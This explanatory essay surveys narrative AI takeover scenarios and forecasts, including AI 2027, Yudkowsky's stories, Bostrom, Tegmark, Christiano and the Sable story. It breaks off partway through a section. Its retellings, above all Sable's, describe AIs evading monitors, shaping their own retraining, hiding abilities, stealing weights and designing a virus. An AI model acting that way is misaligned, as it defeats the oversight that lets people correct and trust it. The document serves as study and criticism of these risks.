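# Detailed narrative scenarios and forecasts of AI takeover

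## What a takeover scenario is and how one is written

An AI takeover scenario is a story about the future, told in order and usually with dates, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes and humans cannot regain it. Stories in which humans narrowly prevent this also count. People who study the risks of AI have written such stories since the 2000s, partly to test whether a general worry about losing control of AI remains plausible once they spell out who does what, in which month, and why nobody stops it. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit group of forecasters, published in April 2025. It begins in mid-2025 and splits near the end of 2027 into two endings, in one of which almost everyone dies.

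*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a game based on *AI 2027* that its author played in Washington with a group that included well-known AI thinkers and people with government experience. In the game, an AI system openly turned against human control. The players took a few months of game time to shut it down in every country and unplug the servers. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere, and the players largely agreed that it would find some way to expand its power. After discussion they judged this a defeat, though other players might have judged differently. Playing the game made them consider how long a worldwide shutdown takes.

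A scenario differs from a forecast, which gives the probabilities of events and need not explain how they come about. For instance, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. A threat model is a claim about cause and effect without dates, such as the claim that a company that rewards its AI for appearing honest will end up with an AI that is good at appearing honest. Most takeover scenarios contain a threat model and add people, places and dates.

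A plan sets out what ought to happen. The group behind *AI 2027* later wrote a plan in story form, *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay the most powerful AI from 2030 to 2040. They call it "a recommendation, not a prediction". They describe *AI 2027* as a prediction rather than a recommendation, even in its more hopeful ending. They think slowing down is the better choice at the point where the endings diverge, but they do not endorse many of the characters' other decisions.

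Scenarios are harder to distinguish from fiction. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, separated the two by method in an earlier story, *What 2026 looks like*. "Most stories are written backwards," Kokotajlo (2021) wrote, meaning that a novelist picks an ending and arranges events to reach it, whereas real events run forward and are not arranged to prove a point. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI forecasts, wrote in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that flourishes in *AI 2027* reminded him of a thriller, and Inference Magazine's review recommended reading it as both a forecast and speculative fiction. It reads as both because the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the forecasters' drafts to make them engaging, so the vividness of a passage does not show how much evidence supports it.

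### The basic terms

To build a modern AI system, developers train a large neural network on data, reward it for doing well at tasks, and try to instil a written set of goals and rules. They do not program its behaviour line by line, and it can end up with goals or habits they did not intend. Such a system is called misaligned. In *AI 2027* this happens because the training process can check honesty only in a narrow range of cases and otherwise rewards claims that merely look honest. Misalignment comes in degrees, from flattering users to knowingly working against the company. Deception here means that an AI system misleads its overseers about what it has done, what it can do or what it aims at.

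Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly all human mental work. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at nearly all of it. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of ability, and takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Timelines and takeoff length are separate questions, so someone may expect human-level AI to arrive late but takeoff to last only months. The length of takeoff matters a great deal in takeover stories because it determines how much time people have to notice a problem and respond.

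Three more terms recur in the forecasts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder as AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The research speed-up, or uplift, is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. At a speed-up of 1.5, a company does in one week the research that would otherwise take a week and a half. The time horizon measures the length of task an AI system can manage. An AI with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled human two hours.

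### Unlikely stories and likely outcomes

Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening, and suppose the steps are independent, so that whether one happens has no bearing on the others. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11 percent.

A reader who finds every step plausible should still give odds of about eight to one against the whole scenario. *AI 2027* has many more than ten steps, and its authors consider some of them improbable individually. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said they had made themselves pick one specific set of goals for the AI systems in the story. The AIs come to value things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as knowledge and influence, for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving that hypothesis a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

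The chance of takeover can be higher than 11 percent, partly because steps are seldom independent. If the first step has an 80 percent chance and each of the other nine has a 95 percent chance given those before it, the product is 0.8 × 0.95⁹, or about 50 percent. Some steps are also included only because a concrete story needs some event at that point. In *AI 2027* the AI systems use a biological weapon, but Lifland regards the outcome as overdetermined once everyone defers to misaligned AI systems that run everything, so another method would also have worked. If three of the ten steps can be replaced in this way, the outcome depends on the other seven, and 0.8⁷ is about 21 percent.

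The larger correction comes from other paths to takeover, because the probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of all the distinct histories that lead to it. Six mutually exclusive stories, each with a probability of 11 percent, would together make takeover about 66 percent likely, although each story would still be unlikely. Nate Soares, a researcher who writes under the name So8res, argues for a strong form of this view in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90 percent, because he thinks most possible outcomes are ruinous and avoiding them takes a narrow and treacherous course.

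However, adding scenarios cannot raise the total probability of takeover above the probability of a premise they all share. If every scenario requires AI systems to come out of training with lasting goals of their own, and the chance of that is 30 percent, then the scenarios' combined probability is at most 30 percent. The total therefore depends mostly on the shared premises, and it changes little when a critic shows that one scenario is improbable or a defender adds another that rests on the same premises.

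By the same arithmetic, a scenario in which the most likely thing happens at each point would be too calm. Lifland gives the example of a drastic event with a 3 percent chance of occurring in any month. A writer who always picks the most likely option will never include it, yet the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 percent, if the months are independent. Lifland suspects that *AI 2027* itself was too calm, though he grants that each additional bizarre event would have given critics another thing to point at.

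### The year in the title

The title *AI 2027* has caused more confusion than anything in the plot, mostly because people mix up the modal and median years of a forecast. The modal year is the single most likely year for an event, and the median year is the one by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. For forecasts of new technology, the median is often later because the event can't happen before the present but could happen decades late or never. For example, a hypothetical forecast made at the start of 2026 might give 10 percent to that year, 20 percent to 2027, 15 percent to 2028, 10 percent to 2029, and spread the remaining 45 percent thinly over everything afterwards. Its modal year is 2027, but its median year is 2029, because the cumulative probability is 45 percent at the end of 2028 and 55 percent at the end of 2029.

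*AI 2027* is one such case. Its authors have said that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the April 2025 medians as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the writing began and changed a few months before publication. Alexander admitted in his launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, that they kept the date partly "because it would be annoying to change". He suggested that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that he thought events would probably go slower.

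Several newspapers missed the distinction. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved to the end of 2030 and Lifland's to the start of 2035. As the AI Futures Project complained, the Guardian, the Independent and others compared the old modal year with the output of the group's new forecasting model and implied that this output was Kokotajlo's view. By default, the model ran on Lifland's median estimates. The Washington Post also compared the old modal year with Kokotajlo's new median. The forecasts have since moved earlier again. By November 2026 Lifland and all his co-forecasters thought that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

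### How the authors wrote *AI 2027*

Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later, Romeo Dean worked part-time on computing power and security, and Alexander came in to rewrite. In the foreword, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe their core procedure as repeatedly asking "what would happen next". They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, took it as given, wrote the next, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the result and started over, many times. They also say that much of the story is guesswork.

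The scenario involves more guesswork from 2027 onward. For 2025 and 2026, the authors mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithmic efficiency and benchmark scores. From 2027, AI systems do much of the research in the story, so each advance speeds up the next and old trends become a poor guide. The authors thought progress could plausibly be five times slower or faster than in the story during the period when AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything.

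To guess how people would react, they ran tabletop exercises, games in which participants play governments, companies and AI systems as a crisis unfolds. The scenario's main page gives their number as about 25, while the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page mentions more than a dozen that informed the story and over 30 in all. A game lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. It starts in the story's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, describes playing the AI in one game in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Each half-hour round stood for a few months, and a dice roll determined that his AI would put its own survival above what was right for humanity.

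Most of the games end with superintelligence, but their paths vary a good deal. Some governments fail to react, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games escalate to world war. The games are useful evidence of how informed people think officials and executives would behave, but not of whether the opening situation will occur, since the rules stipulate it. The games also can't show what a superintelligence would do, and Adler remarks that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would be.

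More than 100 people commented on drafts, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and technical work. The authors also published research supplements on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. According to Lifland, these forecasts influenced the story to different degrees. The group did the computing forecast early and used its numbers in the plot, and it chose the AI's goals from a list of hypotheses drawn up for the goals supplement. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later. They influenced the spacing of some milestones, but the authors mainly used them to explain reasoning they already had, because moving the whole story by a year would have required a lot of rewriting. The 2027 date therefore did not come from the timelines supplement, although the supplement supports it.

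The authors finished the ending in which AI takes over first. They then went back to a branch point, the event or decision after which alternative endings diverge, and wrote a second ending in which humans keep control. Lifland says that a single ending might have made them look more certain than they were. They also tried for a while to write a good ending that would still work if making AI safe took longer than a few months' pause, but they could not find political events leading to it that seemed realistic enough.

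### Older ways of writing the future

Military and business planners had used scenarios long before. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, imagined how nuclear crises and wars might unfold to draw attention to their causes and to the points where leaders could still choose differently. Pierre Wack and his colleagues at the oil company Shell adapted the technique in the early 1970s. Shell's planners typically prepared a small set of contrasting futures so that managers could test a decision against each of them. They did not try to predict which one would happen. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank CFG, applies this approach to AI. It sorts possible futures by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control it, and presents five scenarios, each with two endings.

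*AI 2027* comes more directly from the practice of writing vignettes, which AI Impacts, a research group on the future of AI, took up around 2021. A vignette is a short scenario written to test whether an idea about the future holds together in detail. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) describes writing a draft, asking for comments on its realism, revising it, and repeating these steps until the objections subside. Kokotajlo and Katja Grace organised a two-day online workshop along these lines in June 2021. The announcement, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, gives "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" as an example of the objections they hoped for.

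Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* for that workshop. He wrote a history of 2022, then one of 2023 that assumed the first had come true, and so on through 2026. He conceded that he had to "make a bunch of stuff up" to reach the level of detail he wanted. *AI 2027* later repeated this procedure on a larger scale. At a later workshop, which Lifland and others described in *Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings* (March 2024), participants wrote scenarios in five stages. They then considered when they would expect superintelligence if one another's stories had come true up to a given stage. Nearly all of the 23 people who returned the survey thought the day was well spent, and they generally got more from the writing than from the discussion. This suggests that the exercise helps people clarify their own views, but the survey didn't test whether their stories were accurate.

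Later readers can check a single detailed scenario against events, but a set of contrasting scenarios may be better for choosing policies, since a measure that helps in one future can do harm in another. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of access to the most advanced AI models. Some dangers are reasons to give access only to governments and trusted parties, while the danger that a few people will gather too much power is a reason to spread it widely.

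## Stories of sudden takeover by a single hidden system

The oldest detailed takeover stories centre on one AI system that becomes far more capable than anyone realises, hides this from its developers, and acts openly only once nobody can stop it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote two such stories in 2008 and a much longer one with Nate Soares in 2025. In the years between, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the plot in four phases, and the physicist Max Tegmark wrote a version in which a small group of people directs the AI.

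### Why a hidden system might win

The case for a sudden takeover starts from how fast a machine might improve itself. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine clever enough to improve its own design would get better at finding further improvements and would soon outstrip human intelligence, which he called the intelligence explosion. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues say their institute exists to reduce this danger. An explosion would turn a small lead into a huge one. If ability doubled every three days, a project one month ahead of its rivals would be ten doublings ahead, making it about a thousand times as capable.

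The second part of the case is that an AI system whose aims conflict with those of its developers has a reason to hide them and behave well for as long as it could be switched off. MIRI argues in *What’s an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* that a superintelligence would avoid alarming anyone until it was confident that a first strike would succeed, and that anything it did openly before then would probably serve to distract people. Engineers usually make things safe by learning from small failures, but a system that can judge its own chances would never make the failed attempt that warns them. Developers therefore couldn't use a clean record to tell a safe system from a dangerous one that was waiting.

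This reasoning applies only to a system that already judges its chances well. A less capable one would sometimes misjudge them, and people would catch it. So in these stories the AI must get past that stage either very quickly or unobserved, and the stories differ mainly in how this happens.

### Yudkowsky's two stories of 2008

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, starts with a program that can rewrite its own code and has an internet connection. He compares its progress to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction dies down if each fission sets off slightly fewer than one further fission on average, and keeps growing if it sets off slightly more. Yudkowsky applies the same threshold to an AI's improvements to itself. If each one leads to 0.9994 further improvements on average,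 a single improvement produces

1 / (1 − 0.9994) ≈ 1,667

improvements in all, and then progress stops. If each one leads to 1.0006, the total has no limit. A research team could see modest returns for years and then a sudden jump, after a change too small to look important.

The program has no body, so it needs people to do the physical work. It designs biological molecules that will do what it wants, orders them from commercial laboratories, and pays somebody to combine them or tricks them into doing it. The molecules form a crude molecular machine, which builds better ones. Yudkowsky imagined that this might take about a week. The argument depends on the program designing a working molecular machine at nearly the first attempt, which is harder than getting the money or the human helper. Human scientists would expect years of failed experiments.

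Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (22 May 2008) supports that step. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day the stars begin to change in brightness, and people recognise a message in the pattern. The whole planet works on it while the next pieces arrive very slowly. The humans eventually conclude that they live in a simulation on a computer run by beings who think far more slowly than they do. They hide how much they have understood, get onto the outsiders' network, and have a few outsiders unknowingly build molecular machines, completing the takeover within minutes of the outsiders' time.

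The reader thus sees the takeover from the point of view of the boxed system, which starts with only a trickle of data and a great deal of time to think. A later summary, *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, draws the moral that a huge team of experts going over every bit could deduce something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames of a picture. Rational Animations' *That Alien Message* (2024), an animated version, presents the story as showing how large a superintelligence's advantage could be even under tight constraints.

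The story makes a good case that a fast thinker can learn more from little data than people expect, but a weaker case that thinking can replace experiments. Many different laws of physics can fit the same few pictures, and a designer who knows the right law still has to find out how a particular mixture behaves in a particular vessel. Thinking a million times faster also wouldn't make a slow chemical reaction finish sooner.

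### Bostrom's four phases and Tegmark's Omega Team

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) generalized the plot into four phases. In the first, researchers do most of the work of improving a "seed AI". In the second, the AI becomes better at this than they are and takes over most of the work, and by the end of the phase it is strongly superintelligent. In the third, covert preparation, the AI forms a robust plan for its long-term goals and may hide its intentions from its programmers so that they don't shut it down. If they have cut it off from the outside world, it talks someone into connecting it or finds a technical way out. It then gathers money, computers and helpers. In the fourth, it is so capable that it no longer needs to hide, and it pursues its goals openly.

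To illustrate how an AI might begin acting in the physical world, Bostrom borrows Yudkowsky's scenario of ordering molecules by mail, but he puts little weight on it. He holds that one can foresee the result without knowing the means, provided that the superintelligence has no intellectual peers and humans have not arranged effective safety measures in advance.

This scheme depends mainly on the order of its phases. Self-improvement comes before secret preparation, so the AI is already superintelligent when it first has something serious to hide. If it began to scheme while it was only about as clever as its programmers, they would have a fair chance of noticing.

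Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with a story about the Omega Team, a secret group inside a large company. The team has built Prometheus, an AI that excels only at programming other AI systems, and keeps it on machines that store a copy of much of the web but have no internet connection. Prometheus redesigns itself repeatedly in a single day. The team first has it earn money by doing small online jobs, then by making animated films, and then by inventing products that a network of front companies builds and sells. Thousands of ordinary employees do the physical work without knowing whom they really work for. The team's news and education businesses later win the public's trust, politicians it favours win elections, and an alliance it controls eventually runs the world.

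In this tale, humans use an obedient AI to seize power. Later in the book, Tegmark considers how Prometheus might break out and take over for itself. The tale relies less on new physics than Yudkowsky's stories do, since every stage uses an existing market. But the secret has to hold while more and more people handle some part of it, and no tax office, competitor or journalist can ask where so many good products are coming from.

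### The story of Sable

The middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells the story of an AI called Sable. A SuperSummary study guide retells the plot chapter by chapter. A company called Galvanic has just finished training Sable. Unlike earlier systems, Sable has a long-term memory like a person's, performs better the more machines it runs on at once, and reasons in long lists of numbers instead of English. To test Sable, Galvanic runs it for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. The company gives it hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproven when the book came out.

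AI in Context made a video version of the Sable scenario, and its document *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's calculation of how much Sable thinks in one night. Sable thinks in lists of numbers and produces 100 per second on each chip, or more than a trillion across all its chips in 16 hours. If each list were worth one English word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need about 14,000 years to think as much.

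About 13,000 of Sable's parallel trains of thought work on the mathematics. The others gather knowledge and improve its ways of thinking. Nobody at Galvanic gave it the aim of escaping. Its training included games, exercises in deception and difficult problems, and success at these strengthened a tendency to seek knowledge and use resources efficiently. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, on the book's website, explains the general idea. Training shapes complicated inner mechanisms that produce the wanted behaviour in the training environment, but the same mechanisms may produce quite different behaviour in a new environment or in a cleverer AI. The article compares this to modern humans, whose diets would have been unrecognisable to the ancestors that evolution shaped.

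Galvanic has trained Sable not to escape, and it has monitors that look for thoughts of escape. But after an hour, Sable has had so many thoughts about how to think that it is in effect using a different language, and the monitors raise no alarm. Sable sees that it could achieve more of what it wants without its present constraints. It also knows that Galvanic will train it further the next day by strengthening whatever patterns of thought led to solved problems. So while solving problems, it repeats the thoughts it wants its future copies to have, and the training counts them as part of the solution. It proves several modest theorems. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis but doesn't, because that would attract too much attention.

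In the morning the engineers are pleased and carry out the training as planned. Days later Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers. Once the customers' copies are running on company networks, the planted thoughts become active and the copies start to coordinate. They steal Sable's weights, the eight terabytes of numbers that make up the model. With money and computing power obtained through theft or fraud, they run a new copy on 2,000 GPUs that nobody monitors. The new copy has one hundredth of the hardware Sable had on the first night, but it runs without a break and directs all the others.

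Sable now wants to make itself smarter but has the same problem as its makers. Further training would change its goals, and it doesn't understand itself well enough to redesign itself by hand. Instead, it breaks into Galvanic and replaces the company's next product, a smaller model called Sable-mini, with its own version. When Galvanic releases Sable-mini to the public, Sable has enough capacity to study and influence every person on Earth.

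Over the next two months the copies earn money as remote freelancers by faking video interviews, run scams, befriend lonely people and supply tools to criminals. Sable uses a human go-between to collect advanced robots in a remote barn. After another three months, its main concern is competing AI. It sabotages rival companies' training runs, starts scandals and turns researchers against their employers, but it can't reach some military laboratories that have no outside connection. It therefore looks for a way to weaken humanity as a whole without losing the power stations and chip factories it still depends on.

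Sable builds a version of itself, Sable-mini, that is better at medicine but limited to following orders, and has it design a virus. The virus escapes from an institute in San Francisco through a series of accidents, and the police arrest a researcher whose AI had, according to its logs, repeatedly warned him against the project. Infected people have what feels like a mild cold and develop cancer about a month later. Sable-mini can work out a personal treatment for each patient in about an hour of computing, so humanity gives it every GPU in the world. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of the world's people are dead, including a disproportionate number of AI researchers, and so many jobs are unfilled that nobody opposes automation any more. A year later the cancers return, and factories produce humanoid robots to replace the workers who die.

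Three years after the night at Galvanic, Sable finally understands its own workings well enough to rewrite itself and keep its goals, and it quickly becomes a superintelligence. In about a week it develops molecular factories that may double in number every hour, so one could become nearly 17 million in a day. It builds fusion reactors until waste heat is the only limit, and it boils the oceans to cool the reactors. Sable kills any humans still alive, either deliberately or as a side effect. It turns the solid planets into computers, factories and probes, and sends the probes to other stars.

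### An easy call about the ending

*Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, states that the scenario isn't a prediction and that any one detailed path is very unlikely. The authors predict only the ending. In the book they compare humanity to someone playing the chess program Stockfish, whose moves nobody can foresee although everyone knows it will win. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they explain that they chose this story because it is "plausible and easy to write", and set it in the near future because a later date would have required more invention. They add that ten or a hundred stories with the same ending would have been more convincing, but they had no room for them.

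To make the same point within one story, they give Sable several ways of doing most things. It might steal its weights with the help of corporate spies, through a software flaw, or inside an ordinary file transfer. Having several options does help. If Sable had four independent ways to do it, each with a 40 percent chance of success, at least one would work with a probability of 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87 percent. But Sable has to stay hidden, and a failed attempt can give it away. Suppose each attempt has a 40 percent chance of success, a 20 percent chance of exposing Sable and a 40 percent chance of failing unnoticed. The chance that it succeeds within four attempts and before exposure is then

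0.4 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³) ≈ 0.65.

Further attempts could never raise this above two thirds, and theft is only one of the stages at which Sable must avoid notice. These numbers are invented, and the general point matters more: having many paths to an outcome makes it certain only for a player who can fail and try again.

The chess comparison has a similar limit. Stockfish beats everyone from the normal starting position, but a grandmaster can beat it if it starts without its queen. Sable starts with some borrowed computers, against a humanity that has all the factories, armies and power stations. Yudkowsky and Soares are surely right that some level of intelligence would make up for that, and the end of their story illustrates it. But Sable is well below that level when it escapes, so the easy call about superintelligence doesn't automatically apply to it. Jakub Kraus wrote in Lawfare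 in December 2025 that the book leaves open whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed, as well as how hard alignment is and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds this part of the case the most believable, because the smartest entity around would have many ways to do things no human had thought possible. It recommends the book to readers who doubt this.

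### What reviewers objected to

The most detailed criticism was Clara Collier's review *More Was Possible*, published in Asterisk magazine in September 2025. Collier shares the worry about superintelligence but finds that the book never defends fast takeoff, a sudden jump in ability, although its conclusions rest on one. By Collier's count, the idea gets two sentences in the introduction. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people can study and correct many systems before the dangerous one, and the book's claim that humanity gets only one try would fail. Yudkowsky, responding to an earlier version of the review, said his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff.

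Max Harms, a novelist and alignment researcher, defended this response in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. As Harms points out, Sable can hardly improve itself in the plot until humanity has lost control. He says the story was written that way to show that the book's argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* adds that the story was meant to be especially slow and comprehensible. It calls it equally plausible that Galvanic would simply tell Sable to improve itself, in which case the story could have jumped from the first night to the superintelligence.

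The story still contains one jump, in its first hour. Galvanic's half-dozen safety techniques had worked in tests on earlier models, but they fail with Sable because its thinking changes in kind overnight, before any person has looked at it. If the change had been spread over a year and a series of models, the monitors would have started to miss things while the systems were still too weak to exploit the gaps. A weaker form of Collier's objection therefore holds. The story doesn't require an intelligence explosion, but it does require some change large enough to make the tests on earlier models misleading.

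Harms replies that studying weaker systems never amounts to a second try. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid that people have discovered late. They have learned a lot from building earlier spacecraft, but they still have only one chance to deflect it. An AI that can't take over the world may also have no reason to scheme, so the first one to scheme in earnest could be the first one able to win. This shows that practice on weak systems can't guarantee success, but neither Collier nor Harms has a way to measure how much it improves the odds.

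Several reviewers objected to the use of a story at all. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, from a company that works on automating jobs with AI, complains that parables and the Sable chapters take the place of evidence. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* calls the argument urgent but not well developed. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the EA Forum, expresses disappointment that the book doesn't explain in detail how modern AI works and why current safety methods will probably fail. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the first part of the book makes the case and the story only illustrates it. They invite doubters to write an equally detailed story that ends well. In their experience, such stories make the AI either unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. The challenge is fair, but it means the case depends entirely on the first part of the book. *Book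 Review*, in the newsletter Changing Lanes, finds the main gap there, because the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. When the newsletter reposted the review, its author added that new experiments by the AI company Anthropic suggested this might be starting to happen.

Another complaint is that Sable has no equal in most of the story, whereas real companies release similar models within months of each other. The book's website says this is partly realism, and the book says the story could have been about thousands of superhuman AIs waiting for the day when an attack would succeed. That version avoids the objection, but thousands of systems from different makers would then all have to keep the same secret, and any one of them could gain by giving the others away. Galvanic's caution, which has also drawn complaints, is deliberate. *Why is Galvanic depicted as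 being fairly careful?* explains that a reckless company would have made Sable's success look like cynicism about the industry. According to the same page, the real danger is likely to come from the most reckless company, which would probably be much less careful than Galvanic.

Sable also has abilities that the leading models of 2025 lacked. For its video, AI in Context changed Sable into a scaled-up version of an ordinary language model. This version reasons in text, runs as many separate copies and adjusts its own weights directly. AI in Context concluded that the story didn't need a new kind of AI. One drawback, which they don't discuss at length, is that people can read reasoning written in text, so this Sable has to hide its plans in some other way.

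### What changed between 2008 and 2025

Collier's broadest criticism is that nothing essential in Yudkowsky's argument has changed. In the 2000s Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI by hand and doubted that neural networks would lead far, a doubt he has since called a mistake. He argued then that an AI's values would change beyond recognition as it rewrote itself. The 2025 book instead attributes the problem to training, because developers grow their systems and can't write values into them. To Collier, a conclusion that stays the same when its premises are replaced looks "selectively permeable to evidence". A second, separate reason can also strengthen a conclusion, but only if each reason is good by itself. The older reason reappears in the book's story, where Sable fears losing its goals and puts off improving itself for three years.

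This delay reverses Bostrom's order, in which the AI becomes superintelligent and then prepares in secret. Sable prepares in secret and weakens humanity before it becomes superintelligent. Molecular machines, which gave the AI victory in a week in the 2008 chapter, appear only after Sable has won. It wins with money, fraud, a disease and humanity's dependence on its help, much of which a capable criminal organisation could manage. The individual steps are easier to believe than those in the earlier stories, but Sable has to stay hidden for about three years among people who can still stop it, while the earlier AIs needed to hide only briefly.

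Self-improvement has also become less private than the early stories assumed. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company handing a growing share of its AI development to its own systems, though none could yet design its successor unaided. Such a feedback loop runs through a whole company, in view of its staff, rather than inside a single program over a weekend.

Yudkowsky and Soares list other possible openings for their story, including one without any breakthrough. In it, AI spreads slowly through the economy and often pursues aims slightly different from the intended ones. People keep patching the problems, and things go mostly well. Then, on an ordinary Tuesday, the world passes the point at which the AI systems could push humanity aside if they acted together.

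## Stories of takeover through ordinary training and deployment

Yudkowsky and Soares only sketched the version in which AI spreads through the economy until people can no longer take back control. Paul Christiano, Andrew Critch and Ajeya Cotra had already written such stories between 2019 and 2022. In their stories, companies train AI systems in the usual way and sell them profitably to willing customers. No AI has to steal its own weights or hide on rented computers, because its owners give it computers, bank accounts and eventually factories.

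The case for expecting this kind of failure rests on existing incentives. Machine learning improves a system by trial and error against some measure of success, so it works best where people can measure success quickly. A company that hands decisions to such a system gains on competitors that keep people in charge. People correct the failures they notice, but they do so using the same method, while the systems become too numerous and complicated for anyone to check. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that some risk would remain even if one removed almost every aggravating factor on his list.

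### Getting what people measure

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but trial and error is much less help in finding out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society Bob wants. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to raise people's wealth on paper than their real control over resources. Machine learning widens the gap between how well we can pursue the two kinds of goals, because it can search through far more strategies than people can.

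At first the measures and the real aims mostly agree. Later, companies find that the most profitable strategies involve manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces keep complaints down by suppressing them, and investors who want to improve the world are surrounded by advisers who persuade them that they have improved it. People see some of this and choose better measures, but eventually choosing measures also becomes too complicated for them, and they hand it to machines. Many people have a vague sense that something is wrong, though they are also getting richer. The AI systems involved are not simple tools, a point the summary of a later online discussion makes under the heading *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*.

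Societies have pursued flawed metrics for centuries and have usually coped. Christiano grants that the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying. But he expects human reasoning to stop being competitive, whereas a corrupt official today is no cleverer than the people investigating him. This assumption needs examining because, if AI also makes people much better at judging hard-to-measure results, the gap might not keep growing. The essay gives no way to tell which effect will be larger.

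### Failing together

The second half of *What failure looks like* adds AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training searches through many ways of behaving and strengthens those that score well. A system that seeks influence will score well too, because performing well gets it more work and trust. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals would lead an AI to seek influence, which makes them more likely. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might settle on roughly the right goals before it is clever enough to gain anything by pretending to have them.

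Once such systems exist, they are hard to remove. If people give more responsibility to whichever systems seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Occasionally a failure causes a scandal, for example when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. But if people deal with small failures efficiently, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would frighten them into a larger response.

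The disaster comes during a war, a cyberattack or some other shock. Until then, influence-seeking systems behave well because people could punish them or take their resources away. The shock removes that reason for many of them at once, so they can all turn against people without coordinating. A good record would therefore mislead people. Suppose, for example, that a thousand systems each have an independent 1 percent chance of failing in any year. About ten fail each year, and the rest keep things running. Now suppose they fail only during a certain kind of shock, which occurs in 1 percent of years, and then all fail together. The average is still ten failures a year, but all thousand happen at once, about once a century.

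Christiano also describes a bloodless version, in which generals give an order to a mostly automated army and nothing happens. He didn't think outcomes like these were the most likely. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, he guessed that the possibility of failing to align AI made the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation. He thought the loss would be close to 100 percent if people were certain to fail completely.

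### Nothing bad on camera

Two years later, Christiano (2021) wrote *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which AI systems faithfully pursue what their training rewarded and have no hidden goals. The failure is "outer" because the fault lies in the reward. He deliberately made alignment harder, and society more competent, than he expected.

The story begins with a boom in which AI systems run factories, design robots, choose investments and plan the purchase of military drones. Soon nobody understands the designs well enough to evaluate them directly, so people judge them by their results. These results can be misleading. A financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme because the balance looks excellent until the client tries to withdraw the money. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the messages coming out of it so that all seems well.

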